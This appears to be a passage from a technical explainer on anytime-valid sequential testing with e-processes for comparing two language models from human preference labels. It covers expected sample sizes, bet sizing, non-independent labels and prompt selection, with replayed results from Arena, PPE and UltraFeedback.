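The evaluator can stop after the eleventh label and declare A better. The original Hoeffding rule, checked after every label, would have stopped at the tenth, but without a valid guarantee.

If the money had run out after label 8, the evaluator could have stopped without a verdict and resumed later from 8.54. A test with a preset sample size does not allow this. In the Mechanical Turk replays that ran out of pairs, the evaluator could likewise have generated more pairs and continued.

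### How many labels it takes

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evaluator can estimate the number of labels from the average amount that each one adds. If A's win rate is $p$, the best constant bet is $\lambda = 4(p - 1/2)$. Each label then adds on average

$$D = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p)).$$

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the win rate from one half, which measures how much information a label gives for telling the two apart. The logarithm of the process has to climb from 0 to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the expected number of labels is about

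$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

For a win rate of 0.6125, $D$ is 0.02553. With α = 0.001, the estimated average is 6.908/0.02553, or about 271 labels. The last label usually carries the process slightly past the threshold, which can raise the average by as many as eight labels.

Evaluations that continue until they reach a verdict use 271 labels on average, close to the Hoeffding planning figure of 273. The two figures are close because $D$ is approximately twice the square of the margin when the margin is small. But a single preset check at 273 labels has only about an even chance of reaching a verdict. The number of labels used has a standard deviation of about 144 across runs, so the evaluator should have well over 271 requests available. When workers always prefer A, an e-process with the largest possible bet needs 10 labels, compared with 14 under the Hoeffding rule.

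Majority votes still need more labels. If all requests are alike and the win rate is 0.6125, two workers plus a tiebreak need about 305 labels with the best bet for that design, and a majority of five needs about 403.

The figure of 271 assumes that the evaluator already knows the best bet. A poor choice does not weaken the guarantee, but it can take far more labels:

| Bet size λ | Factors for A and B | Expected labels at a win rate of 0.6125 |
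|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 394 |
| 0.45 (best) | 1.225 and 0.775 | 271 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 848 |
| 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | Usually never reaches the threshold |

An evaluator can estimate the best bet from earlier labels, or run many bet sizes and average the results. Averaging equally over all win rates above one half would take roughly 330 labels in this example, about a fifth more than the ideal. Johari and colleagues use a similar average, weighted towards the effect sizes they expect. In their simulations, getting the spread of the weighting wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened tests by less than 5%.

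Stopping early also tends to make the observed lead too large. To pass the original Hoeffding rule at 100 labels, A needs a share of at least 69%, even if its true win rate is 61%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes a stricter plan for evaluators who also want to know the size of a difference. Under this plan, evaluators continue until the result is significant and the range of plausible values is narrow enough. The range comes from a *confidence sequence*, a set of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value at once.

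### Labels that are not independent

The guarantee requires that earlier labels do not help predict whether the next one will favour A, beyond what the win rate already implies. Drawing a new random worker and a new random request for each label satisfies this condition. Collecting several labels on one request violates it if the evaluator multiplies in a separate factor for each label.

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and all workers agree on every request. Ten labels on a request where A is better multiply the process by $1.2^{10}$, or 6.19, and ten on a request where B is better multiply it by $0.8^{10}$, or 0.11. The average factor is 3.15 instead of 1, so the process will often produce a false winner.

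The evaluator can instead treat all the labels on a request as one observation and set $y$ to the share of workers who preferred A. An average varies less than a single label, so the evaluator can place larger bets and gets some benefit from the extra labels, which the Hoeffding rule does not provide.

Workers who label many requests cause a similar problem, because their earlier choices reveal their tastes. Molitor and colleagues therefore count each respondent as one unit in experiments where people choose repeatedly between profiles, such as political candidates. An evaluator with 50 workers could update the process once per worker, using the share of that worker's choices that went to A.

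### Stopping early and choosing prompts

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank language models with e-processes. For each pair of models they run two processes, one betting on each model, and the first to reach $1/\alpha$ decides the winner. If one model is better, the chance of choosing the other is at most α. If the models are exactly equal, either process could produce a false winner, so the threshold has to be $2/\alpha$ to keep the total chance of a false winner at α. At a win rate of 0.6125, the higher threshold adds about 27 labels.

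Their method also chooses which prompts to use. Suppose a test has two equally important prompts, and workers prefer A 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so A's overall win rate is 75%. According to their analysis, an evaluator who knew these figures would do best to use the first prompt about 58% of the time.

To keep the overall win rate as the target, the method multiplies each factor by the ratio of the prompt's intended frequency to its actual frequency, which is 0.86 for the first prompt and 1.20 for the second. At α = 0.001, the expected number of labels falls from about 53 to 48. If workers preferred A 75% of the time on both prompts, choosing between the prompts would not save any labels.

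The possible saving depends on how much preferences vary between prompts. Near a tie, the formula from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues implies that an evaluator who knew these preferences perfectly would save about $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ of the labels, where κ is Fleiss' kappa. For the two runs of the hard comparison on Mechanical Turk, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.38, that would be roughly 21% and 28%. A real evaluator has to predict the preferences, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did with a language model. The guarantee still holds if the predictions are bad, but the evaluator uses more labels than necessary.

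They replayed existing comparisons from three datasets: 46 models from Arena, 19 from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which also draws on Arena votes, and 17 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. A sorting algorithm chose which models to compare next, so most pairs never needed a direct comparison. The table shows the share of available labels used by merge sort, one of these algorithms.

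| Error tolerance | Prompts | Arena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every pair | Random | 15.2% | 28.5% | 14.6% |
| 0.05 for every pair | Chosen by the language model | 14.4% | 28.1% | 12.2% |
| Adapted to each pair | Random | 12.9% | 25.9% | 11.7% |
| Adapted to each pair | Chosen by the language model | 9.7% | 21.7% | 7.6% |

Most of the reduction in labels came from sorting and early stopping, since random prompts with a constant tolerance already used less than 30% of the labels. Choosing prompts helped more when the tolerance varied between pairs. But in another version, which began with strict tolerances and relaxed them, choosing prompts increased the number of labels on all three datasets.

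The lowest budgets, about 7% to 22%, do not come with 0.999 confidence. The adapted tolerances could be as high as 0.99 for a single pair, which gives almost no protection against error. On Arena, the final merge-sort ranking agreed with 60.1% of the preferences in the data, compared with 62.6% for a ranking built from all the labels and 50% for a random order.

For a comparison of two models, the benefit of choosing prompts is less certain. When the language model chose the prompts, 57% of Arena pairs needed fewer labels than with random prompts, but the standard error was seven percentage points. The figures were 57% for PPE and 59% for UltraFeedback, with smaller standard errors. Saving one label cost between two and ten cents in language-model fees. That is cheap compared with paying an expert to read two long answers, but Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues paid only two cents per label.

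These experiments do not test whether a second label on the same prompt is ever worthwhile, because the language model chose from unlabeled prompts and each choice led to one new label. The proof assumes that earlier labels do not change the chance that A is preferred on a given prompt.

Lee's finding that reallocating labels between types of prompt rarely helps does not rule out savings like these, of 10% or even 30%, because Lee's proof ignores constant factors. The proof considers the worst case, in which the whole difference between two models lies in the type with the fewest labels relative to its importance. Sampling each type in proportion to its importance avoids neglecting any type.

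The two methods also learn about prompts differently. Lee used some labels to find promising types of prompt, and in simulations this used more labels than it saved when the difference between models was spread evenly. Because Arena prompts almost never repeat for a given pair of models, Lee had to group them into broad types, for example by language. A language model that reads each prompt can make finer distinctions without using labels. Lee's final test used only the labels from the selected types, so it measured the win rate on those types and not on all prompts.

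Random prompts are therefore a reasonable default for comparing two models. Choosing prompts becomes more attractive if labels are expensive and a pilot with two labels per request shows a high kappa. The higher the kappa, the less a second label on the same request adds.
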